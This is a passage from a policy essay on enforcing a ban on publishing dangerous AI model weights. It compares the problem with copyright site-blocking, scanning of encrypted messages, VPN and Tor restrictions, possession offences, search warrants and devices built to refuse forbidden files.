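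The French blocks seem to have had some effect. Arcom reports that the audience of illegal sites fell by 35 per cent between 2021 and 2025, though legal services also improved over that period. A quarter of internet users still say they watch or download content illegally. French officials currently check each reported sports site before blocking it. Arcom wants to replace these checks with automatic blocking during matches, while its staff supervise the copyright owners' detection systems.

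Italy shows the danger of blocking websites within minutes. Since February 2024, copyright owners there have entered domain names and IP addresses into a system called Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. In October 2024 the system blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and people across Italy lost access to their files for several hours. In 2025, researchers led by the University of Twente found that the system had affected hundreds of legitimate websites, while the pirates moved to new addresses. The old addresses often stayed blocked, which harms whoever rents them next. In January 2026 the Italian regulator fined Cloudflare more than €14 million for refusing to apply the blocks on its public DNS service.

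A Barcelona court authorised Spain's football league, LaLiga, in December 2024 to have internet providers block IP addresses that carried illegal streams. Many belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large number of websites through shared addresses. Shops, personal sites and software services unrelated to football became unreachable in Spain during matches. Cloudflare challenged the order, but the court upheld it in March 2025.

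A regulator blocking sites that offer banned models would have less excuse for such mistakes. Few websites can afford to host a terabyte-sized file for the public, so officials could check each one by hand and contact its operator before blocking anything. The pressure to hurry would be strongest in the first hours after a leak. Officials could respond quickly with an emergency block that expires after a day or two unless a judge renews it, so that an innocent site isn't left offline for months. They should also use DNS blocks rather than block IP addresses that several sites share, even though DNS blocks are easier to evade.

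### How far the copyright comparison holds

People sharing a very large banned model would be easier to catch than people sharing songs. A song takes up a few megabytes, whereas Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Uploading one full copy over a home connection at 100 megabits per second would take nearly 35 hours. Few people will give up that much disk space and bandwidth, so the swarm of computers sharing such a model would probably be small, and investigators could check every address in it. A 10-gigabyte model is smaller than many video games, so its size would not deter sharers in the same way.

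A large upload is weak evidence on its own, however, because people who back up their videos may also upload more than a terabyte. If internet providers flagged every heavy user, they would flag far more innocent people than sharers of banned models. Joining the swarm and checking a piece of the file is more accurate and less intrusive, because it gives investigators a reason to suspect a particular connection before they ask the provider for the subscriber's name.

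Speed is a more serious problem. In the 2008 experiment, half of the notices arrived more than 21 hours after the monitors had seen the address. A gigabit connection needs about three and a half hours to transfer a copy of Kimi K3. If everyone who had a copy passed on one more in each such period, a single leaked copy would become 64 in 21 hours. French subscribers can ignore two warnings, months apart, before they risk prosecution. An enforcer trying to contain a leak would have to act within hours, when it has the least evidence and is most likely to make a mistake.

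Copyright enforcement and a ban on publishing weights differ most in what counts as success. Arcom can reasonably be pleased that illegal peer-to-peer use has fallen by more than 80 per cent, even though 1.3 million people continue, because each person who stops pirating may pay for a film. A ban meant to prevent a pandemic would fail with leakage on that scale. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each copy has the same independent chance of being deleted. Even if that chance is 99 per cent, about ten copies will survive on average. For an even chance that none survives, each copy would need a 99.93 per cent chance of deletion, which no copyright campaign has come close to achieving.

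Still, a surviving copy is dangerous only if someone who would misuse it has it or can get it. Monitoring can help because investigators can easily find any swarm that strangers can easily find. If sharing in public regularly led to prosecution, most people with a copy would keep it to themselves or share it only with people they trusted. A would-be attacker without the right contacts might then never find it. Monitoring public swarms could therefore make a dangerous model much harder to get, even if investigators didn't find every copy or search the computers of people nobody suspects.

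This works less well against an organised group, which needs to find only one willing source. It also pushes the remaining sharers into invitation-only groups and encrypted chats, where investigators can't get a list of addresses from a tracker. Investigators would instead have to infiltrate the group, persuade a member to inform on the others, or gain access to its messages.

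## Encrypted messages, VPNs and anonymity networks

Reading a private group's messages is hard because WhatsApp, Signal and several other popular apps use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it, and the company carrying it can't. People who share a banned model can also hide their IP addresses with a VPN, which relays their traffic through a company's servers, or with Tor, a free network run by volunteers. Tor passes traffic through three volunteers' computers in turn, so that no single volunteer knows both who the user is and which site the user is visiting.

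| Tool | What it hides | What others can still see |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The content of messages and attached files, from everyone but the sender and recipient | The messaging company can usually see who contacts whom, when, and how much data they send |
| VPN | The sites a customer visits, from the internet provider; the customer's IP address, from those sites and from other computers in a swarm | The VPN company can see the customer's address and the sites |
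| Tor | The same things as a VPN, and also the link between user and site from each volunteer | The internet provider can often see that the customer is using Tor |

When a monitor joins a file-sharing swarm and finds someone using a VPN, it gets only the VPN company's IP address. If the company keeps no logs, investigators can't use that address to trace the customer. A government trying to stop private copying would be tempted to weaken VPNs and other privacy tools. It could require devices to scan files before encrypting them, make VPN companies log connections or check customers' identities, or ban the tools outright. These measures would affect everyone who uses the tools, including the many companies whose staff connect to the office through a VPN.

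Encrypted messages and Tor are poor ways to move the largest models. WhatsApp limits attachments to 2 GB, so a 10 GB model would take five messages and Kimi K3 would take 780. Over Tor, at an assumed 10 megabits per second, the 10 GB model would take a little over two hours and Kimi K3 about two weeks. Someone sharing a model is more likely to encrypt it, store it elsewhere and send friends a link and a password, which fit in one message.

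### How client-side scanning works

Client-side scanning gets round encryption by checking files before the device encrypts them. The usual design has five steps:

1. An organisation compiles hashes of forbidden files.
2. A technology company builds the list into an app or operating system and installs it through ordinary updates.
3. The device compares the user's files with the list.
4. If a file matches, the device reports it to the company, which may check it again with other software or a human reviewer.
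5. The company reports confirmed matches to the authorities, and the organisation keeps adding hashes to the list.

Detecting images of child sexual abuse is the strongest reason yet given for scanning files on people's own devices. Almost nobody defends these images, the same ones circulate for years, and each new copy harms the child again. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple would have learned of matches only once an account had about 30 of them, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Customers could have avoided the scan by not using iCloud for their photos.

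Researchers quickly found weaknesses in Apple's hashing program. *Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by Hal Abelson and 13 other security specialists, reports that outsiders took barely two weeks to extract the program from existing iPhone software. Within 48 hours of the program's publication, others had made innocent pictures whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. Someone could send such pictures to a rival to get the rival reported, or send out thousands to swamp the reviewers. The paper also cites an experiment on other hashing programs in which tiny changes hid 99.9 per cent of images from detection.

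Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). It explained why the following August in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) reports that the company had concluded it couldn't build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* quotes Apple's warning in the letter that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

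Supporters of scanning think Apple gave up too easily. The Kansas Attorney General told the company in a letter that its inaction had made iCloud a leading service for distributing abuse images, and that Apple reported far fewer of them than other platforms did. He also reminded Apple of its earlier assurances that the system would hardly ever flag an innocent person.

Abelson and colleagues object to client-side scanning in general, not only to Apple's design. They call it "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", because it searches everybody without a warrant or a reason for suspicion. It could also reach further than a wiretap, since the same software can search files the owner never meant to send. Determined criminals will switch apps if the scanner is part of a messaging app. Building it into the operating system would let it monitor every app, but anyone who finds a bug in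 it might be able to do the same.

These arguments apply only partly to model weights. Exact hashes would prevent the attack with innocent pictures, but they would miss altered models. The device would need one of the fingerprint tests described earlier to recognise those, and users could study the test at home until they found a way round it.

### The European scanning law

EU law normally forbids messaging companies to inspect private messages. From 2021, a temporary exemption let them voluntarily scan for child abuse, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 when lawmakers failed to agree on an extension. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) restored the exemption in July, until 3 April 2028. The regulation acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. It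 doesn't cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to exclude scanning on the device just before encryption.

Negotiations on a permanent law have gone on since 2022, when the European Commission proposed rules that would have covered encrypted messages too. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest of leaked and official documents, negotiators provisionally agreed by June 2026 to leave encrypted content out. They still disagree about what companies may look for in unencrypted messages, and about whether searches must be aimed at particular users and approved by a judge:

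- At least nine national governments want companies to be free to search unencrypted messages for known abuse images, new images and grooming.
- The European Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at particular users and approved in advance, by a judge according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.
- The Council presidency, which negotiates for the governments, had no mandate in October to accept the Parliament's version for private messages, as Alexandersson (2026) reported in *Chat Control 2*.

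The agreement on encryption may not hold. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Irish presidency had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists had just signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a post by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. As of 5 December, no EU law requires client-side scanning.

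ECLAG, a coalition of child-protection groups, has a serious answer to the Parliament's position. It argues in its *Briefing note on the proposed CSAR* (2025) that investigating judges can already authorise the monitoring of suspects, so a law limited to suspects would add little. ECLAG adds that lists of known images exist only because someone first detected those images as new. Europol's director also expressed grave concern in March about losing the exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

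### Official figures on accuracy

The best official figures come from the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), which collects what companies disclosed about voluntary scanning.

| Company | Errors in 2024 | How the company counted them |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54 per cent (10 of 1,834) | Items matched by hash that human reviewers then rejected |
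| Meta | 0.12 per cent (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Decisions reversed after users appealed |
| Yubo | 13 per cent | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | Not calculated | The company said it had too little data |

Meta's figure is probably too low because it leaves out people who were wrongly flagged but didn't appeal. The contrast between Google and Yubo matters more. Matching a file against known images rarely goes wrong, but software that tries to judge the meaning of a conversation makes many more mistakes.

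The Commission also reports that some tools wrongly flag as few as one in 50 billion items scanned, whereas the percentages in the table are shares of the items flagged or removed. Microsoft scanned about 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and found about 26,000 that showed child abuse, or one in 370,000. At that rate, even a perfectly accurate scanner has to examine hundreds of thousands of lawful files to find each illegal one.

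It is harder to settle whether the results justify this. The Commission found that police had identified thousands of children in the period it covered, but concluded that the data were insufficient to say definitively whether the exemption was proportionate. It added that nothing indicated the exemption was disproportionate. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls this an argument from ignorance and points out that the Commission couldn't link companies' reports to convictions. He is right that a government should justify an intrusion before making it permanent. But poor records of convictions don't show that the reports were useless, and identifying a child can matter even if nobody goes to prison.

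All these figures describe scanning on companies' own servers, so they are weak evidence of how well a scanner would work on a device whose owner wants to defeat it. They are also a poor guide to the benefits of scanning for weights, because finding a copied model wouldn't rescue anyone. The benefit would depend on whether the person with the copy, or someone who got it from them, would have used it to do harm.

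### Whether a scanner could be limited to weights

A legislature can write limits into a scanning law. The EU's temporary regulation permits scanning only to combat child sexual abuse, and requires companies to use the least intrusive technology available and delete data about suspected cases within 12 months. Contracts can also set limits. According to an earlier European Commission report, companies get PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, free under a licence designed to prevent any other use.

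Such limits have not stopped the method from spreading. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of hashes for terrorist propaganda. The extension may have been reasonable, but it shows how easily a company that matches files against one list can add another. China set a worse precedent. As Abelson and colleagues recount, from 2009 the government required a program called Green Dam on every new PC. Officials described it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them. Its bugs let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

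A list of banned models would be easier to audit than a list of abuse images. Researchers can't lawfully collect abuse images to check what a secret list contains, but a regulator could publish the name and hash of every banned model, and anyone who already had the file could confirm the entry. If an official slipped in the hash of a leaked government document, people who had that document could find its hash on the list.

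The scanner can be limited to a short list of exact files, but it would then catch mostly careless people. The messaging app can't recognise a model that a user has encrypted before attaching it, and a user who sends a link attaches no file to scan. To catch these users, the enforcer would have to search the text of messages for links and passwords, or build the scanner into the operating system so that it could inspect the model whenever someone opened it. Even an enforcer with no interest in censorship would therefore have a reason to widen the search.

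### VPN rules in democracies

Since 2022 India has required VPN companies to check customers' identities, record their names, addresses and IP addresses, and keep the records for at least five years. Several large companies responded by removing their servers from the country. India also requires large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message when a court or authorised official orders it. The rule applies only to serious offences and doesn't require companies to disclose the message's content, but they still need some way of tracing messages to comply.

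In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed making online services with more than 5,000 users identify their customers and keep some data about them. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and a VPN, objected and began moving some of its equipment abroad.

Most of the recent proposals elsewhere are about children or copyright.

- In Britain, demand for VPNs jumped in July 2025 when pornography sites had to start checking visitors' ages. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to stop VPN companies from serving children, which in practice would mean checking every customer's age. The government opposed the amendment and chose to consult on the idea.
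- A Michigan bill introduced in September 2025 would make internet providers block VPNs and similar tools.
- Wisconsin legislators considered making pornography sites block VPN users, but dropped the clause in February 2026.
- Utah adopted a law in 2026 under which an adult site must treat visitors who are physically in Utah as being there even if they use a VPN.
- Denmark's government proposed outlawing the use of VPNs to reach blocked or foreign streaming services, then withdrew the idea in December 2025 after public criticism.

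The Utah law shows how a rule can burden VPN users without mentioning them directly. A site can't tell where a VPN user is, so it may have to check every visitor's age or block VPNs. A site that hosts models would have the same difficulty if a ban applied in only some countries.

Identity checks would make it easier to trace people who share weights through a law-abiding VPN company, but they would also create a record of every ordinary customer's identity. They would do little to trace someone who rents a server abroad and sets up a private VPN, which takes a competent programmer less than an hour.

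### Russia's restrictions

Russia has tried most of these measures. It blocked the Tor Project's website in December 2021, when the country had more than 300,000 daily Tor users, about 15 per cent of all Tor users. Its regulator has blocked many VPNs, and in July 2024 Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store at the regulator's request. Russia also bans advertising for VPNs. Since September 2025 Russians can be fined for deliberately searching for material on an official list of "extremist" works, and courts can treat the use of a VPN as an aggravating factor in a crime.

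Evasion is still common. In a 2025 survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, about a third of respondents said they used a VPN at least occasionally. Tor's volunteers help users get around the blocks with bridges, which are relays with unpublished addresses, and with software that disguises Tor traffic.

Restrictions can still deter people who aren't very motivated. In a 2019 paper, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang reported on an experiment that gave Beijing university students free access to a tool for getting round Chinese censorship. Free access alone had almost no effect on how much foreign news the students read, because many never used the tool and few who did were looking for news. A ban on VPNs might likewise discourage someone mildly curious about a forbidden model, but it would be much less likely to stop a group that had already decided to build a weapon.

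People who need these tools for their safety have the most to lose. Meduza, a Russian news outlet based in Latvia, has been blocked in Russia since March 2022, and since January 2023 anyone who works with it has risked prosecution. Its readers in Russia need a VPN or a similar tool to reach it, and a source who writes to its reporters needs encryption to avoid arrest. In December 2025 a court in the Urals used the law on searches to fine a 20-year-old man 3,000 roubles, about $40, for looking up two military units fighting for Ukraine.

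Anonymity also has harmful uses, though these seem to be a small share. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson estimated in 2020 that about 6.7 per cent of Tor users on an average day visited hidden sites, which exist only within Tor. They treated these visits as a sign of probable illicit use. The share was 7.8 per cent in free countries and 4.8 per cent in unfree ones. The measure is crude, since some hidden sites are lawful and people can commit crimes on ordinary ones. It still suggests that most people use Tor to visit ordinary websites privately, and that blocking Tor in a country like Russia would stop more lawful use for each illicit user than blocking it in a free country.

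If democracies made companies build scanners and identity checks, authoritarian governments would find it easier to demand them. Apple can refuse to create a scanner for one country on the ground that none exists, but it could not say that after building one for Europe. China would be one of the most important parties to a global ban, and it would have both the power and a motive to extend the scanner's use. Its counter-terrorism law already requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data.

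### What a publication ban would need

A government can forbid developers to publish weights, and order hosts to remove them, without weakening encryption or VPNs. If an employee leaks a model through Tor, investigators can start with the developer's own records of who opened the files. If they suspect someone of passing copies on, they can ask a judge for a warrant to seize that person's phone. They can also send an undercover officer into a private group. These methods are slow and will miss some copies, but they don't involve searching everyone.

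To stop every private copy, a government would have to scan all devices, identify all VPN users and suppress software that doesn't comply with the rules. Much encryption software is free to copy and modify, so the government would have to track down banned programs as well as banned models. Even then, people could still share models on portable drives.

None of the main AI proposals includes this. Gladstone's licensing plan, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, MacCarthy's safety assessments and Anthropic's proposed testing law all focus on developers, hosts, chips or data centres. The objection is therefore a prediction that governments would go further after a narrow ban failed.

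Experience with other restrictions gives the prediction some support, because officials in France and Britain responded to evasion by targeting VPNs. French courts began ordering internet providers to block pirate sports streams in 2022, and in May 2025 they extended such orders to VPN companies. In Britain, age checks made VPNs popular, and proposals to restrict them soon followed.

Message scanning has met much stronger resistance. More than four years of negotiation have not produced a European duty to scan encrypted messages for child abuse material, even though child abuse is a more familiar harm than AI misuse and has identifiable victims and well-organised advocates. When the British Parliament gave its regulator the power to require such scanning in 2023, ministers said the regulator would use it only once suitable technology existed. A ban on weights would probably not be enough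 by itself to win support for scanning, unless someone had already used a leaked model to kill many people.

Orders requiring VPN companies to block sites that offer banned models therefore look fairly likely, while compulsory scanning of private messages looks unlikely. Suppose there is a 64 per cent chance of a leak within five years, as in the invented example earlier, and a one in ten chance that a leak leads to compulsory scanning. The chance of a leak that leads to scanning would then be about 6 per cent. Scanning would affect so many people that this risk is too high to ignore, but it is a much weaker reason to reject a ban than the claim that a ban can't work without scanning.

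Scanning for weights is most likely to come about through the debate over scanning for child-abuse images. If phones already had scanners for those images, adding the hashes of a few banned models would take almost no extra work, and a frightened legislature might do it in a week. For anyone worried about this outcome, the European negotiations on child-abuse scanning therefore matter at least as much as AI bills. A publication ban could also include an exclusion for encrypted messages, modelled on the EU's temporary regulation. A later legislature could repeal the exclusion, but it would have to do so openly and defend the change.

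## Searching and locking personal computers

A weights file ends up on somebody's own computer. The graphics card's memory mainly determines what the owner can do with the file, because a model runs fast only if its weights fit into that memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that one such card, at under $2,500, could run open-weight models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. One example is EXAONE 4.0, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025. Its 32 billion weights take up about 16 GB at 4 bits each. It scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent seven months earlier. The best closed model that July scored 87 per cent. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune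 them to such tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. But Kimi K3 needs server hardware. Its 1.56 TB of files would fill the memory of 49 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $122,500 at Epoch's price, not including the machines to hold them.

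A ban that covered only very large models would soon miss some that run on a gaming PC and perform as well as the previous year's best models. A ban defined by capability would cover those too, but governments would have to enforce it on private computers. They could make it a crime to possess the weights and search suspects' computers, or they could require all computers to block the weights from loading.

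### A crime of possessing a model

England and Wales have gone furthest towards a possession offence for AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating images of child sexual abuse (CSA), defined as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so a file of weights can qualify. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

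A defendant can escape conviction by proving one of these defences:

- Someone sent the tool unasked, and the defendant didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.
- The defendant neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.
- The defendant was preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or working for the intelligence services or for Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

Under a separate protection for internet companies, a host commits no offence by storing a customer's file if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Because hosts aren't liable for files they haven't identified, they have no legal reason under this section to search everyone's storage, which spares customers some surveillance.

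The offence has not yet been tested in practice. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect in June, as the law firm DWF explained in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under section 255, a minister chooses when section 72 takes effect. In late August the government's legislation website still listed it as not in force.

Its wording would also suit a publication ban poorly, because a prosecutor has to show that somebody made or adapted the tool for a particular criminal use. That covers an add-on trained to produce abuse images, but not the general image model it modifies. Frontier models aren't trained to start pandemics, so a ban on dangerous general models would need an offence based on what a model can do, or on a list of named models. Most people holding a listed model would have it for ordinary reasons. Many wouldn't know they had it, since uploaders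 often don't name the model they started from, and under the British scheme these people would have to prove in court that they didn't know.

Parliament did not go this far for a related technology. In the same Act, the offence on "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, covers making and supplying them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police instructions on the offence. An EU ban on such tools began on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) describes it as a rule for providers, who may not put these systems on the European market without adequate safeguards.

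Britain has a longer record with an offence of possessing dangerous information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 forbids having a document likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is now 15 years. Judges have confined the offence to material that by its nature gives practical help to terrorists, so a train timetable doesn't count. In 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham who was researching terrorism, over an al-Qaeda manual he had downloaded from a US government website. He had an excellent excuse, but police had already detained him when he gave it. They held him for about a week, released him without charge and later paid him £20,000. People who study dangerous models would run the same risk, and the defences in section 72 don't mention academic research.

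The closest US proposal to a possession offence is Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. It would ban the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. Violations would carry the same penalties as under export-control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine if wilful. 404 Media reported that people who download DeepSeek could be jailed under the bill.

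That reading requires a court to treat a download as an import, which is plausible because the bill covers intellectual property as well as goods. Even then, the bill would not make possession an offence. Someone who downloaded R1 before the ban began, or copied it from a neighbour, would have imported nothing illegally. To prove a case, investigators would want records of what crossed the border and when, so they would go first to hosting sites and internet providers. Congress has not enacted the bill.

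An American law against merely possessing weights would also be harder to defend if courts treat weights as speech. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for keeping obscene films at home. The Court made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), because punishing possession helps destroy the market for material made by abusing children. A government could try a similar argument about weights that help people make pathogens. But it would be relying on the risk that the owner or someone else will misuse a private copy, whereas producing child pornography has already harmed a child.

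### What a search on suspicion requires

A possession offence need not mean inspecting everyone's computer. American police normally need a warrant to search a home computer. Under the Fourth Amendment, a judge can issue one only with probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence will be there, and the warrant must describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. English police apply to a magistrate, who must have reasonable grounds to believe that a serious offence has been committed and that the premises hold valuable evidence of it.

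European human-rights law adds a proportionality test, under which a search may not harm privacy more than its purpose justifies. Germany's Constitutional Court applied an especially strict version in 2008, when it struck down a law that let the domestic intelligence agency of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia search computers secretly over the internet. The court held that such a search needs a judge's approval and factual signs of a concrete danger to something of overriding importance, such as human life. Officials could probably meet that standard if they believed that a particular group was using a model to design a virus, but knowing only that someone liked to collect models would not be enough.

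In a case about weights, the grounds for suspicion would usually come from outside the home. An investigator might have received a piece of a banned file from a suspect's connection in a BitTorrent swarm, have a tip from an informer, or find the suspect's name on a seller's phone. Electricity use would be little help, because an RTX 5090 graphics card can draw up to 575 watts whether it is running a video game or a chatbot. American police also couldn't freely look for the card's heat, since the Supreme Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that they need a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to look for cannabis-growing lamps.

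Warrants reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them. In 2011 police arrested Nigel Lang, a drugs counsellor in Sheffield, on suspicion of sharing child-abuse images, because an officer had typed an extra digit in an IP address. Hertfordshire Police eventually paid him £60,000. An IP address should therefore count as a reason to investigate further, and rarely as enough to justify forced entry.

Searching suspects affects far fewer innocent people than monitoring everybody. Suppose a country has 50 million home computers, of which 1,000 hold a banned model. Police get tips about 500 homes and half the tips are right, so they search 250 innocent households. A scanner on every computer would inspect 49,999,000 machines that hold nothing illegal, about 200,000 times as many. A police search is far worse for a family than an automatic check that finds nothing, but hardly 200,000 times worse. However,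 the scanner might find all 1,000 copies, while the police would find only 250. For someone who thinks one copy could kill millions, this difference may outweigh the intrusion on innocent people.

The scanner also stays in place after it has finished looking, ready for a longer list. A warrant expires.

The number of searches would depend on where the tips come from. Britain's National Crime Agency reports about 1,000 arrests a month for online child sexual abuse, and many of those cases begin with a report from a company that scans its customers' files. Similar scanning for model weights would give police more leads and so lead to more searches. But the suspicion behind each warrant might rest only on a software match, and scanning for rare files is prone to false positives.

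A search also exposes private material unrelated to the model, because police usually seize every device in a house and copy the disks, which hold years of letters and photographs. Searching for weights can intrude less than searching for most digital evidence, since an examiner can pick out the largest files, hash them, and run a fingerprint test on any the hashes don't identify, all without reading email. A judge could require this check first and order police to return the computer within days if it found nothing.

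Encryption can defeat even a lawful search. British police can order a suspect to hand over a password, and refusing carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. The 2026 Act will also let customs officers at the border make travellers unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains child-abuse images. American courts disagree about whether the right not to incriminate oneself protects a password. If a legislature extended such powers to model weights, it would put pressure on people who have forgotten a password as well as people hiding something, though it would still be acting against named suspects.

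### Printers that refuse to make guns

The alternative to searching computers is to build the prohibition into them. American legislators have recently tried this with 3D printers, which raise a similar problem because anyone can copy a gun design file and use a cheap machine at home to make the gun.

A 3D printer doesn't receive a picture of an object. The user starts with a design file that describes a shape, and a program called a slicer cuts the shape into thin layers and converts them into movements of the nozzle. A detector could work at three points:

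1. The slicer compares the shape with a library of known gun parts before converting it.
2. The printer's built-in software tries to reconstruct the shape from the movements and then makes the comparison itself.
3. The printer accepts jobs only from approved slicers, which have already checked them.

Until the end of 2025, no American state required any of these. The laws in force applied to people and files. New Jersey bans the distribution of gun files, and California's Assembly Bill 1263, signed in October 2025, is aimed at people who help others make guns unlawfully. In July 2025 Thingiverse, a large library of printable designs, voluntarily agreed with the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, to use automatic detection to remove gun files.

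Early in 2026, three state proposals targeted 3D printers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, asked legislators to make manufacturers block the printing of guns. Washington's House Bill 2321 would have banned the sale of printers without a detector for gun designs that even a user with "significant technical skill" couldn't defeat. California's Assembly Bill 2047 would set up a state list of approved printers, ban the sale of others from 2029 and make it a crime to disable the blocking software.

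Owners of 3D printers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, object to making printers block gun parts. Many of these parts are ordinary tubes, springs and levers, so a detector that recognised them would also reject plumbing parts and toys. Someone who wants a gun can cut a part in two, print the halves and glue them together. Hobbyists build printers from kits and run them on free software that they can edit. A small printer may also have too little computing power to compare shapes, and would then have to send every design, including confidential prototypes and medical devices, to a company's server. The EFF adds that punishing people who disable the blocker would threaten anyone who installs free software on their own printer.

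Supporters reply that most people who print guns aren't engineers, and that a teenager who downloads a file and presses "print" might give up when the printer blocks it. They also have a precedent. Many colour photocopiers are built not to copy banknotes, and Adobe's Photoshop, an image editor, has blocked users from opening images of them for over 20 years, with little harm to anyone but counterfeiters.

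The supporters' point about teenagers is good, but the banknote comparison fails for guns and weights. Central banks control every genuine note and print a pattern of small circles on their notes so that machines can recognise them. Nobody puts such a mark on a gun design. A developer could put one in its weights, but a developer that meant to defy a ban wouldn't, and others could try to remove it by further training.

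Checking weights should still be easier than checking shapes. Model files are large and come in a few common formats. The tool that Bin Adil and Aamir built reads at most about 300 megabytes of a file, which takes a fast drive a tenth of a second. Encrypting the file doesn't help its owner, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. The difficulty is ensuring that the check runs on a machine whose owner can replace the software.

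### Whether a computer can refuse one program

In his January 2012 essay *Lockdown*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that personal computers can't be kept from running forbidden programs without turning them against their owners. Engineers can build a machine that does one job, or a general-purpose computer that can run every program, but he said they don't know how to build one that runs every program except those somebody dislikes. The nearest they can get is an ordinary computer with software that monitors what the owner runs and blocks some of it. That software must hide from the owner or resist removal, since otherwise anyone who wanted a forbidden program would delete it.

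His example was Sony BMG's music CDs of 2005, which secretly installed software on customers' PCs to prevent copying. The software hid every file whose name began with certain characters, and virus writers soon hid their own files by giving them such names.

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s supports part of Doctorow's argument. It shows that no program can inspect every other program and always determine correctly what it will do. Enforcing a ban on weights would only require software to recognise particular files, which is much easier than predicting behaviour. But Doctorow's practical point still holds, because that software would have to be able to override the computer's owner.

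Nvidia tried a similar restriction on graphics cards in 2021. Gamers couldn't buy the cards because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so Nvidia designed the RTX 3060 to detect mining and run it at half speed. The card would run only after the chip, its built-in software and the driver on the PC had verified one another. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software removed the limit completely from most of the restricted cards. Mining was also easier to detect than a banned model would be, because it uses memory in a distinctive way, while a banned model performs the same multiplications as a permitted one with different numbers.

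Doctorow's claim is right about blocking a few programs, but it doesn't rule out blocking all but a few, which is what game consoles do. A PlayStation contains a public key, a number that lets it check the manufacturer's digital signature on a program. When the console starts, a small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after, and so on up to the game. The console doesn't have to recognise forbidden programs, because it refuses everything that its manufacturer hasn't approved. This means that it is no longer a general-purpose computer for the person who bought it.

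These locks vary widely in strength. Hackers worked out Sony's secret signing key for the PlayStation 3 in about four years, because Sony had reused a number that should have been random each time. In 2018 others found a flaw in the Nintendo Switch that Nintendo couldn't repair in consoles it had already sold. Microsoft's Xbox One withstood attack for roughly a decade. A determined company can therefore lock a machine well if it controls the whole design and doesn't need to let customers write software for it.

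iPhones are a closer comparison, because people use them for nearly everything. Apple checks the apps it distributes, and few owners now get round its restrictions. Yet this doesn't keep any model off the phone. Weights are data, and an approved app can load data that Apple has never seen. Apple's own store offers apps that download open-weight models and run them on the phone. To enforce a ban, Apple would have to make each of these apps check its weights against a list, and do the same for web browsers, which can also run small models.

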